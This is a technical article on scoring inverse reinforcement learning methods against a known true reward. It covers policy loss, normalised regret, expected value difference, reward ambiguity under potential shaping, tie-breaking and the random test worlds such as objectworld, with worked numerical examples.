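# Scoring inverse reinforcement learning against a known true reward

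## What does it mean to test a learned reward against the true one?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. It represents the agent's goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each event. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes applications that include predicting taxi routes, teaching a remote-controlled helicopter an expert pilot's manoeuvres and helping robots move among pedestrians. Economists have studied much the same problem for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about noise,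 the economists' model and a widely used form of IRL predict exactly the same choices.

It is hard to judge an IRL method on real behaviour, such as a pilot's, because there is no known true reward function to compare with the learned one. Experimenters usually get around this by choosing a reward function themselves, simulating someone who pursues it, and checking how well the method does without seeing that function.

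### Worlds, policies and value

The simulated world is nearly always a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s' | s, a) of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R(s, a, s'). Some researchers let the reward depend on the state alone, or on the state and action.

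A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, given the current state. Its value from a state s is the total reward an agent can expect by starting there and following π, with later rewards counting for less:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ], where s₀ = s.

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. Every finite MDP with discounting has at least one. To find it, it helps to have a value for single actions. Write Q⋆(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

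Q⋆(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ max over a' of Q⋆(s', a') ].

Only one function solves this equation, and an optimal policy simply takes, in each state, an action with the highest Q⋆.

Suppose there are two rooms, left and right, and at each step the agent either stays or crosses. The reward is 1 for every step that ends in the right room and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. From the left room, crossing immediately and then staying has value 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Waiting one step before crossing has value 0.9 × 10 = 9, so crossing immediately is better by 1.

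### Two things one might want from IRL

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) separated two tasks that people had tended to treat as one. The first, reward learning, is estimating the unknown reward function as accurately as possible because the reward itself is of interest. This is useful for modelling how animals learn, or for building a poker program that exploits what a particular opponent cares about. The second, apprenticeship learning, is observing an expert in order to decide how to act oneself.

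For the second task, Ramachandran and Amir argue for learning the reward rather than copying the expert's actions directly, because the reward is usually a more compact and portable description of the task. If the environment changes, a copied policy may be useless, but an agent with the reward function can compute a new policy.

The two tasks call for different standards of success. If the goal is to train an apprentice to do the expert's job, the inferred reward doesn't have to match the expert's real one, as long as the apprentice does the job well. But if the goal is to understand a person's preferences, a false account of them is a failure even when it leads to the right actions, as Skalse and Abate (2024) say of their own work in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The goal also affects which data to collect. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning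 with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to train an apprentice, so it chooses which demonstrations to request based on regret, the true value lost by following the apprentice's policy instead of the best one.

### The test, step by step

The standard test goes like this:

1. The experimenter builds an MDP and draws a true reward for it, often at random.
2. A simulated demonstrator pursues the true reward, and the experimenter records its states and actions.
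3. The experimenter gives the method this record and, in the classical version, everything about the MDP except the reward.
4. The method returns a learned reward.
5. A planning algorithm computes the policy that is optimal for the learned reward.
6. The experimenter works out the value of that policy under the true reward and compares it with the best value anyone could have achieved.

The shortfall in the last step is the policy loss. In a small MDP, the planning algorithm can find the optimal policy exactly, so any shortfall comes from the learned reward, not from bad planning. The demonstrator acts on the true reward and the final scoring uses it, but the method being tested never has access to it.

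Ramachandran and Amir ran an early version of this test. They generated random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states and drew the true reward of each state from a Gaussian distribution. They then simulated two imperfect demonstrators. One learned by trial and error, with its learning rate set so that it got reasonably close to the optimal policy without reaching it. The other maximised expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, slightly fewer than the task's full horizon. They measured both the distance between the learned and true rewards and the policy loss, and their method clearly beat the earlier algorithm of Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell on both measures.

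The choice of demonstrator matters because every IRL method assumes something about how behaviour relates to reward. The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator is optimal. A common alternative, which Ramachandran and Amir's method uses, is Boltzmann rationality, where the demonstrator chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ⋆(s, a)). Better actions are then more likely, but the demonstrator still makes mistakes, with fewer at higher β. If the experimenter simulates exactly the kind of demonstrator that the method assumes, the test is easier to pass. Ramachandran and Amir's two demonstrators didn't follow the Boltzmann formula, which makes their result somewhat more impressive. Skalse and Abate later proved that even a mild error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

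Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) still use this protocol in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated expert pursues one hidden reward in several worlds with different transition probabilities, and the method chooses where to request the next demonstration. They then compute the optimal policy for the learned reward in each world and take the largest loss of true value as the score, where value includes a bonus for randomness in the policy. Their method needed as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that its competitors did to learn an equally transferable reward.

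These scores require knowing the true reward. Arora and Doshi point out that researchers can therefore use them only while still developing a method.

### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

In general, even a good method with plenty of data can't recover the true reward, so the test can't just check whether the learned reward matches it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that the reward remains unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, and they credit Russell with seeing this at the outset.

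The crudest example of ambiguity is the reward function that is zero everywhere. Every policy has value zero under it, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. Less degenerate examples are also easy to find. Ramachandran and Amir draw a four-state MDP in which one action leads at random to any of three states, and observe that a high reward in any one of the three would reasonably explain the same policy.

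The scale of the reward is also ambiguous. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c multiplies the value of every policy by c, so the ranking of policies and the set of optimal policies don't change.

The most important case is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced. Assign any number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, and change the reward to

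R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

This can change the reward of nearly every transition by an enormous amount, and yet it changes no optimal policy. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the paper, gives a short proof. Take the Bellman equation for R, subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s') on the right:

Q⋆(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max over a' of (Q⋆(s', a') − Φ(s')) ]

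= E[ R'(s, a, s') + γ max over a' of (Q⋆(s', a') − Φ(s')) ].

This is the Bellman equation for R', with Q⋆ − Φ as its solution. So shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), and the best action stays the same. The proof works for any transition probabilities if the discount factor doesn't change.

Intuitively, an agent gains potential when it enters a state and gives it back on leaving, so it can't profit by going in circles. Agents can exploit bonuses that lack this property. Klassen recounts a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise riding away from it, so the cyclist rode in circles around the starting point.

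Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any change to the reward apart from shaping and positive scaling may change the optimal policy in some MDP. But in one particular MDP, many other changes are harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, adding 10 to the reward for the first outcome and subtracting 10 from the reward for the second leaves the expected reward unchanged, so the demonstrator behaves the same.

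How much ambiguity remains depends on the demonstrator. An optimal demonstrator reveals only which actions are best, whereas a Boltzmann-rational one also reveals by how much, because it makes small errors more often than large ones. If β is known, this determines the scale of the reward, and it rules out the all-zero reward unless the demonstrator acts completely at random. Even so, Skalse and colleagues proved that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward only up to shaping and the sort of reshuffling between outcomes just described. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a similar result to continuous states and actions, for demonstrators who get a bonus for randomness. In that setting, shaping remains undetermined, as do the rewards of events that never occur under the demonstrator's policy.

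### What this means for scoring

Return to the two rooms, and suppose that two methods have each returned a learned reward.

| Transition | True reward | Learned reward A | Learned reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the left room | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cross from left to right | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Stay in the right room | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross from right to left | 0 | −10 | 0 |

B is much closer to the true reward by ordinary measures. It is wrong about one of the four transitions, and its Euclidean distance from the true reward is 2, while A is wrong about three and its distance is about 13.5. But A is the true reward after shaping, with a potential of 0 on the left and 10 on the right. The optimal policy for A goes to the right-hand room and stays there, which achieves the full true value of 10. The optimal policy for B goes to the left-hand room and stays there, because B gives 2 per step there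 and only 1 on the right. That policy's true value is zero, the lowest possible.

So a learned reward need not match the true one numerically to produce good behaviour, and a close match is no guarantee of it. Arora and Doshi conclude that one should compare the true values of the policies instead. (Another option is a distance that treats rewards as identical when they differ only by scale and shaping.)

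Scoring a learned reward by the behaviour it produces can also be too lenient. Suppose the example has a third room, behind a locked door off the right-hand room, where the true reward is 0 and the learned reward is 5 per step. While the door is locked, this error can't affect behaviour, so the learned reward gets a perfect score. If the door is unlocked, the policy that is optimal for the learned reward goes into the third room and stays there for ever, earning no true reward.

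This error differs from shaping, though the two are indistinguishable in the original environment. Gleave and Toyer (2022) make the same distinction in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: scale and shaping never affect the optimal policy and can be ignored, while other differences do affect it, though perhaps only in states the demonstrator never visited. Skalse and Abate prove that, under each of the standard assumptions about the demonstrator, the remaining ambiguity does no harm as long as the learned reward is used in the environment it was learned in. The guarantee does not extend to new environments, which is unfortunate because portability was the main argument for learning a reward. Demonstrations from a second environment can help if it differs enough from the first, which is why Villin and colleagues have their expert perform in several.

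## How is policy loss defined and computed?

Ramachandran and Amir gave each of their two tasks its own loss function. For reward learning, they write the true reward R and the learned reward R̂ as lists of numbers, one per state, and measure the distance between the lists. This is the reward loss. They give two versions, the sum of the absolute differences, ‖R − R̂‖₁, and the Euclidean distance, ‖R − R̂‖₂. For apprenticeship learning, they compare values instead. V⋆(R) lists the best value that any policy can achieve from each state under the true reward, V^π(R) lists the values that policy π achieves, and the policy loss is

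L_p(R, π) = ‖V⋆(R) − V^π(R)‖_p.

The p-norm of a list x is (|x₁|^p + |x₂|^p + …)^(1/p). With p = 1, it adds up the losses of all the states. Larger values of p give more weight to the biggest losses, and in the limit, p = ∞, only the biggest one counts. No state's loss can be negative, because no policy does better than the optimal one from any state. So the policy loss is zero only when π is optimal from every state.

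### The calculation

In the standard test, π is the optimal policy for R̂. After the planning algorithm finds π, the test does not use R̂ again.

Next, find the true value of π. Ramachandran and Amir let the reward depend only on the state and count the starting state's reward in full, so the value of a fixed policy satisfies

V^π = R + γT^π V^π,

where T^π is a square table holding the probability of moving from each state to each other state under π. Unlike the Bellman equation for Q⋆, this one has no maximum in it. It is an ordinary system of linear equations, one per state, and its solution is

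V^π = (I − γT^π)^(−1) R,

where I is the identity matrix. The row of the inverse matrix for state s gives the expected number of visits to each state by an agent that starts in s and follows π, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying by R then adds up visits times rewards. The last step is to subtract V^π from V⋆ and take the norm.

For example, suppose a start state pays 0 and offers three actions, which lead to states L, R and U respectively. These states are absorbing, meaning the agent can never leave them, and they pay 1, 0.8 and 0 per step. The true reward, written r here because R names a state, is r = (0, 1, 0.8, 0), with the states in the order start, L, R, U. The discount factor is 0.9.

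Suppose a method gets L and R the wrong way round and returns (0, 0.8, 1, 0). The reward loss is 0.4 as a sum, or about 0.28 as a Euclidean distance. The optimal policy for the learned reward goes to R. Under that policy, the row of the inverse matrix for the start state is (1, 0, 9, 0): one visit to the start, and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 discounted visits to R. The true value from the start is therefore 9 × 0.8 = 7.2. Going to L would have earned 9 × 1 = 9. The absorbing states have the same value under every policy, so

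V⋆ − V^π = (9, 10, 8, 0) − (7.2, 10, 8, 0) = (1.8, 0, 0, 0),

and the policy loss is 1.8.

A loss of 1.8 is hard to judge on its own, because multiplying every true reward by 100 would raise it to 180. Normalised regret divides the loss by the gap between the best and worst achievable values, so it doesn't depend on the scale of the true reward. Shaping the true reward doesn't affect it either, since that shifts the best and worst values equally. The worst policy here goes to U and has value 0, so the normalised regret from the start is 1.8 / (9 − 0) = 0.2. In general, one can find the worst policy by solving the MDP again with the sign of every reward flipped.

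### Which states count

Only one state in the example has any loss, so every p gives 1.8. Now put a corridor of ten cells in front of the choice. The cells pay nothing, the agent can only walk forwards, and it starts at the far end. The learned policy still makes exactly one mistake, in the same place, but the scores change:

| Score | Without corridor | With corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over all states | 1.8 | 12.4 |
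| Average over all states | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Loss from the agent's starting state | 1.8 | 0.63 |
| Normalised regret from the starting state | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The sum rises because each corridor cell's value depends on what happens at the end, so each cell adds its own loss. The loss from the starting state falls because the mistake is now ten steps further away. A sum over states can therefore grow because of the world's layout, even when the method makes no more mistakes.

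Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, score methods by this sum. They note that it is a rescaled average in which every state is equally likely, and that the largest single loss can't exceed it. Reviewers objected that the measure might be biased, and Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis agree that weighting the states differently could change which method scores best. But they found that the policies from their best method were "strictly dominating". That is a good answer to the objection, because if one policy is at least as good as another from every state, no weighting can reverse their ranking.

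One could instead weight each state by how often the optimal policy visits it in the long run. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call this problematic for some MDPs, and the example shows why. In the long run the optimal policy is always in L, where the policy for the swapped reward loses nothing, so the swapped reward would get a perfect score.

Another option is to weight the value from each state by the probability of starting there, as Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012) do in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Errors in places the agent never reaches then don't add to the loss. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes a 10 × 10 gridworld with only two possible starting states, to test whether a method can concentrate on the parts of the world that matter. A method that used its demonstrations to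 learn about every cell equally would do badly there on regret, though it might have a lower reward loss.

### Which policy to score, and against what

Policy loss averaged over the starting states is called expected value difference (EVD). It comes from a 2011 paper by Levine, Popović and Koltun, *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. They find the optimal deterministic policy for the learned reward, measure its expected discounted reward under the true reward function, and subtract this from the true policy's expected discounted reward.

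They scored a deterministic policy for the learned reward, although their simulated demonstrator was random. The demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, except that its action values included a bonus for randomness. They chose not to score a random policy of this kind because that would unfairly penalise methods that don't assume such a demonstrator.

Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report EVD for both the deterministic and the random policy. Their method computes the reward from distances in a curved space, and given enough demonstrations, one version did best on both scores. But the two scores can disagree, because the scale of the learned reward affects how random the random policy is and has no effect on the deterministic one. In the L/R/U example (with only one action available in each absorbing state), the exact true reward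 gives a random policy that goes to L about 86% of the time and loses 0.26 compared with the best policy. If a method returns the true reward divided by ten, the deterministic policy is still perfect, but the random policy goes to L only 45% of the time and loses 2.3, more than the deterministic policy loses when L and R are swapped. This seems a fair penalty for a method that assumes a demonstrator with this known level of randomness, but not for one that assumes an optimal demonstrator, because the scale can't be inferred from an optimal demonstrator's behaviour.

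There is also the question of what to compare the learned policy with. Arora and Doshi define the inverse learning error as

‖V^(π_E) − V^π‖_p,

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy and both values use the true reward. If the demonstrator is optimal, this is just the policy loss. If not, there's a problem, because a norm discards the sign of the difference. Suppose the demonstrator in the L/R/U example tosses a coin to choose between L and R, so that the value of its policy is 8.1. A method that recovers the true reward produces a policy worth 9. A method that swaps L and R produces one worth 7.2. Both get an inverse learning error of 0.9. Keeping the sign would tell them apart, at the price of a score that can go below zero.

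Using the best policy as the reference avoids this and also lets one score the demonstrator. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis did so with simulated demonstrators of varying skill. Policies from their best method had a much lower loss than the demonstrator's policy, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. An older method they tested, based on game theory, stayed close to the demonstrator's performance but never exceeded it. If they had used the demonstrator as the reference, the older method would have had an error close to zero and their best method a larger one.

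### Ties

Arora and Doshi observe that the error can be zero even when the learned policy differs from the true one, provided both are optimal. This is harmless because both policies earn the same true reward.

Ties under the learned reward are a bigger problem. If the learned reward is zero everywhere, for instance, all the actions in the L/R/U example tie, and the planner may pick any of them. The loss is 0 for L, 1.8 for R and 9 for U. Many programs break ties by taking the first action on the list, so a method that has learned nothing gets a loss of 0 if L is listed first.

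One fix, described in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026), is to average the true return over all the policies that are optimal for the learned reward. For the zero reward, averaging over the three deterministic policies gives a loss of 3.6, or a normalised regret of 0.4. Using the worst of the tied policies instead gives a loss of 9. This is stricter, but it penalises a reward that has one bad policy among its ties as heavily as a reward that ranks U strictly highest.

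Instead of using this score, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rank 500 recorded trajectories by total reward under the learned and true reward functions, and measure how well the two rankings agree. Their tasks are setting pandemic lockdown rules, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and controlling vehicles on a highway. Training even one policy for these tasks takes a lot of computation, and finding one optimal policy, let alone all of them, is intractable.

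### Counting matching actions

A simpler measure is how often the learned policy chooses the same action as the demonstrator. Arora and Doshi describe a version that uses the percentage of demonstrated actions that the learned policy reproduces. Ratia and colleagues use the share of all states in which the two policies agree. Counting demonstrated actions doesn't require knowing the true reward, so it also works on real demonstrations.

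The trouble is that some actions matter far more than others. In the L/R/U example, a policy that goes to R and one that goes to U each make one wrong choice, but they lose 1.8 and 9. Ratia and colleagues found much larger discrepancies in a simulated sailing task, where the agent must reach a goal quickly as the wind changes. Most moves cost a few units, but sailing into the wind costs 100,000. They compared three IRL methods, with several ways of approximating a gradient that all three need. Here are four of the nine results, each an average over ten runs:

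| Method | Approximation | States with matching action | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Policy held fixed | 93.91% | −11.76 |
| Policy matching | One step | 93.91% | −416.44 |
| Policy matching | Policy held fixed | 91.05% | −2035.15 |
| Multiplicative weights | Policy held fixed | 85.43% | −395.45 |

The expert's value was −11.76, so the first method did as well as the expert while disagreeing with it in 6% of states, presumably because several actions were equally good there or because those states had little effect on the value. The second method had the same match rate, but its policy was far worse. The last method had the lowest match rate of the four, yet it achieved a higher true value than both versions of policy matching. Ratia and colleagues attribute most of the lost reward to a few moves into the wind.

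This task also shows a weakness of normalised regret. The worst possible policy sails into the wind whenever it can, so its value is at most about −100,000. Dividing by a gap that large gives the second method a normalised regret of less than 0.5% for its loss of 405, even though it sailed badly by any ordinary standard. When the worst policy is catastrophic, any policy that avoids catastrophe has a low normalised regret, so it helps to report the raw loss as well.

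### Scoring the demonstrator under the learned reward

One can also turn the comparison round, and ask how suboptimal the demonstrator's behaviour would be if the learned reward were correct. Write J for the value of a policy averaged over the starting states. The reverse measure is

J⋆(R̂) − J^(π_E)(R̂),

the best value achievable under the learned reward minus the value of the demonstrator's policy under the same reward. Since it doesn't involve the true reward, one can compute it for a real demonstrator. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) gives a reason for caring about it: the only thing that demonstrations tell us is how well a single policy performs relative to the best one.

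But it isn't a substitute for policy loss. In the L/R/U example, with an optimal demonstrator who goes to L, the two can be very different:

| Learned reward for L, R, U | Policy loss | Reverse measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 1, 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1, 1.01, 0 | 1.8 | 0.09 |
| 1, 0, 1.01 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1.8 or 9 | 0 |

In the third row, the learned reward slightly prefers U to L. The demonstrator looks almost perfect under this reward, but an agent acting on it goes to U and gets the worst possible outcome. In the last row, the zero reward scores perfectly whatever the demonstrator did.

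The measure itself does not stop a method from returning a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) rule this out by requiring all the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1, which also fixes the scale. This still allows a constant reward, under which every policy is again optimal. They therefore choose, among the rewards consistent with the demonstrations, one that maximises the gap in value between the demonstrators and a baseline policy known to be worse, such as acting at random. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024), an earlier paper with two of the same authors, proposed much the same remedy for the zero reward.

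Kim and colleagues score their results with a reverse measure that uses the truly optimal policy in place of the demonstrator's. They ran their method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, their method's score fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while a standard method's score fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. This is good evidence that their method uses the extra demonstrators better. But a method that returned a constant reward would have scored a perfect 0, so the score is informative here only because their method has a separate safeguard against constant rewards.

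The measure also depends on the scale of the learned reward, since halving every learned reward halves the score. Kim and colleagues give this as one reason for dropping the measure when they apply their method to a language model. Instead, they check how often the learned reward ranks the optimal response above one with a single error. They say a constant reward gets only 0.5 on this test. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* considers a multiplicative version of the reverse measure. Using a ratio of values would remove the dependence on scale, and the zero reward would then give zero divided by zero instead of a perfect score.

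Knowing that a demonstrator is imperfect can also prevent the zero reward from scoring perfectly. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) covers the case in which the demonstrator's suboptimality lies between a lower and an upper limit, and scores a reward by how far outside that range the demonstrator's suboptimality falls under that reward. Every policy is optimal under the zero reward, so the demonstrator's suboptimality is zero, which is outside the range if the lower limit is above zero.

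### Choosing a policy when the reward is uncertain

The methods so far return a single reward, but Ramachandran and Amir's method returns a probability distribution over rewards. This distribution, called the posterior, combines prior beliefs with evidence from the demonstrations. An agent still needs a single policy to act on, and the natural choice is the one with the lowest expected policy loss. Searching through all policies for it would be hard, but Ramachandran and Amir prove that it is the optimal policy for the average of all the rewards, weighted by probability.

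For p = 1, the proof is short. The value of a fixed policy π from state s is w(s, π) · R, where w(s, π) is the row of discounted visits from the inverse matrix. The row depends on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on the reward. So

E[V^π(s, R)] = w(s, π) · E[R],

which is the value of π in an MDP whose reward is the mean, E[R]. The optimal policy for the mean reward makes this as large as possible from every state at once. The expected loss from s is E[V⋆(s, R)] − E[V^π(s, R)], and the first term doesn't depend on π, so the same policy minimises the expected loss from every state. It therefore minimises the expected sum.

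The argument works equally well if some states count for more than others, so it covers EVD. It's also convenient that the posterior mean minimises the expected squared Euclidean distance from the true reward, so the same learned reward is the best choice for both tasks. (Someone who preferred the sum of absolute differences would take the median for each state instead.)

With normalised regret, one has to divide each possible reward by the gap between its best and worst values before averaging. Otherwise, rewards with large numbers would have too much influence on the choice.

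Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem "for all p", and that is false. The following counterexample is a fresh calculation, not one from the literature. Suppose that two rewards, A and B, are equally likely. In state 1 the agent chooses between options a and b, and in state 2 between c and d. Each choice ends the episode, and the options have these values:

| Option | Under A | Under B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
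| State 1: a | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| State 1: b | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| State 2: c | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| State 2: d | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The optimal policy for the mean reward is (a, c). If A is true, this policy loses 0.9 in state 1 and nothing in state 2. If B is true, it loses nothing in state 1 and 0.9 in state 2. Either way, the sum and the maximum of the losses are both 0.9.

The policy (a, d), which is best under B, loses nothing if B is true. If A is true, it loses 0.9 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, for a total of 1.9 and a maximum of 1. Its expected total loss is 0.95, so (a, c) is better for p = 1, as the theorem requires. But its expected largest loss is 0.5, compared with 0.9 for (a, c), so the theorem fails for p = ∞. It also fails for p = 2, where (a, d) has an expected loss of 0.67 and (a, c) still has 0.9. For every p above about 1.1, (a, d) has the lower expected loss.

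Ramachandran and Amir show that the policy for the mean reward does best on average from each state, then mistakenly conclude in the last line of the proof that it minimises the expected norm. For p above 1, the expected norm also depends on whether large losses in different states occur together. The losses of the policy (a, d) are concentrated in one scenario, where taking the maximum counts only one of them. The theorem would be correct for all p if one averaged each state's loss over the possible rewards before taking the norm. Ramachandran and Amir used p = 1 in their experiments, so the error doesn't affect their results.

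Ramachandran and Amir had argued for using the mean reward, because when the posterior has several separate peaks, the highest one isn't as representative as the mean. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead propose using the single most probable reward. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains their objection that the mean reward may have an optimal policy inconsistent with what the demonstrator did. That happens in this example, where (a, c) is optimal under neither A nor B, so no demonstrator who was optimal for one of the two rewards would follow it.

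Who is right depends partly on the choice of p. Suppose A is slightly more likely than B, at 51%. Then A is the most probable reward, and its optimal policy is (b, c). This policy has an expected total loss of 0.93, slightly worse than the 0.9 of the optimal policy for the mean reward, but its expected largest loss is only 0.49, compared with 0.9 for the other policy.

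## How are the random test worlds built?

Policy loss depends on the world as well as on the learned reward, as the corridor example showed, so experimenters rarely rely on a single world. They write a program that generates random worlds and score each method in several of them. The program's settings can change which method scores best.

### Random MDPs

The simplest random worlds have no spatial layout. Ramachandran and Amir's random MDPs had N states, from 10 to 1,000, with independent Gaussian rewards. They don't report the number of actions, the discount factor, the variance of the rewards or how they drew the transition probabilities, so anyone repeating the experiment has to choose these. One easy way to generate the transition probabilities is to draw N numbers from an exponential distribution for each state and action, then divide each number by their sum.

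A drawback of letting every action lead to any of the N states is that the choice of action matters less in large worlds, because good and bad destinations average out. If the values of the states have standard deviation σ, the expected value of the next state varies between actions with a standard deviation of about σ/√(N + 1). That is 0.30σ with 10 states and 0.03σ with 1,000, so a wrong action matters about a tenth as much in the larger world. The effect of a wrong action doesn't shrink in this way if each action can lead to only a few states.

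Both of Ramachandran and Amir's demonstrators are easy to code. The one that learns by trial and error uses Q-learning. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action, and after each step it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ R(s) + γ max over a' of Q(s', a') − Q(s, a) ],

where α is the learning rate. The other demonstrator looks k steps ahead. To find its policy, start with a value of zero for every state, apply the right-hand side of the Bellman equation k times, and take the action that is best in the last round.

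Ramachandran and Amir plot each loss against N, with one curve for each pairing of a demonstrator and a method. Their Bayesian method did better on both losses with a uniform prior, although the true rewards were Gaussian, so its advantage didn't come from a prior that matched how they had generated the rewards.

The gap between the curves is more informative than their height. The policy loss is a sum over states, so if a method loses the same amount per state in every world, its score is 100 times higher with 1,000 states than with 10. The reward loss is a Euclidean distance, which grows with √N for N states if the typical error per state stays the same, so it would be 10 times higher over the same range. A rising curve therefore doesn't show that a method performs badly in large worlds. The policy-loss axis stops at 30, which is 0.03 per state for 1,000 states. Whether that is small depends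 on the variance of the rewards.

Independent rewards are also unlike those of most real tasks, where similar situations tend to have similar rewards. Ramachandran and Amir built a second set of worlds to reflect this: adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon, collecting treasure and avoiding guards and traps. A state consists of the agent's position and some yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has a key. States that differ in only one respect count as neighbours. For these worlds they used a prior borrowed from the physics of magnets, the Ising model:

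P(R) ∝ exp( −J Σ R(s)R(s') − H Σ R(s) ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbours. If J is negative, neighbours probably have similar rewards, and H shifts the rewards up or down overall. With this prior, their method had a significantly lower reward loss than with a uniform or Gaussian one. The method was otherwise the same, so the gain came from matching the prior to the world.

Their other priors can also be used to draw true rewards. They suggest a Gaussian or Laplace distribution when most rewards are negligible, and a beta distribution for planning problems, where most states have low rewards and a few goals have high ones. But the beta density they print is symmetric, so it would produce as many high rewards as low ones. A planning world needs unequal parameters, such as 0.01 and 0.09, which put most rewards near the bottom of the range and about 8% of them in the top tenth.

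### Objectworld

Levine and colleagues introduced objectworld, a gridworld in which the reward depends on nearby coloured objects. One can build it as follows:

1. Make an N × N grid, usually 32 × 32, with five actions: a step in each of the four directions, and staying put.
2. Give each action a 30% chance of moving the agent in a different, random direction.
3. Place objects on random cells. Give each one an inner colour and an outer colour, drawn from C possible colours.
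4. Set the reward to +1 in cells that are within 3 cells of an object with outer colour 1 and also within 2 cells of one with outer colour 2. Set it to −1 in all other cells within 3 cells of outer colour 1, and to 0 everywhere else.
5. Describe each cell to the learning method by 2C numbers, the Euclidean distances to the nearest object of each inner and each outer colour.
6. Record demonstrations of 8 steps each.

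Only two of the 2C distances affect the reward. The rest are distractors, and the experimenter can add more by raising C. Another version has 2CN yes-or-no features, which record whether each distance is less than 1, less than 2, and so on up to N. On a 32 × 32 grid, that makes 128 features with two colours and 768 with twelve.

Levine and colleagues' paper doesn't give the number of objects or the discount factor, but they also published their full MATLAB code. Rusu and colleagues, who still use objectworld in 2026, add that no two objects share a cell and that if a colour is missing, its distance is a constant larger than any distance in the grid. They describe the 30% slightly differently, as the chance that the agent's action is chosen at random. If the random choice can be the intended action, that action happens 76% of the time instead of 70%.

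The reward rule is designed to defeat linear methods, which weight each feature and add up the results. Among cells near colour 2, those also near colour 1 have a reward of +1 and the rest have 0, so being near colour 1 has to raise the reward. Among cells far from colour 2, those near colour 1 have a reward of −1 and the rest have 0, so being near colour 1 has to lower it. No sum of separate contributions from the two colours can do both, so a linear method can't even rank the four kinds of cell correctly. The yes-or-no features don't help, because each concerns only one colour.

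Levine and colleagues write that their experiments were "intentionally chosen to be challenging for algorithms that construct rewards as linear combinations", and they would expect older methods to do about as well as theirs if the right features were already known. Their method models the reward as a Gaussian process, which assumes that cells with similar features have similar rewards and learns which features matter. Given 16 or more demonstrations, it found rewards that performed as well as the true one. Maximum entropy IRL, a popular linear method, did consistently worse, even in a version that pushes the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. This is good evidence that the Gaussian process can learn interactions between features, but the experiments don't measure how often real rewards have such interactions.

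The same reasoning helps explain Rusu and colleagues' results. In one version of their method, the reward is −½ Σ (φᵢ − θᵢ)², where the φᵢ are the features of a cell and the θᵢ are learned. This is again a sum with one term per feature, so it can't reproduce the objectworld rule. Their hyperbolic versions measure distance in a curved space, where the reward doesn't split into separate terms. Rusu and colleagues suggest that this is one reason the hyperbolic versions do better.

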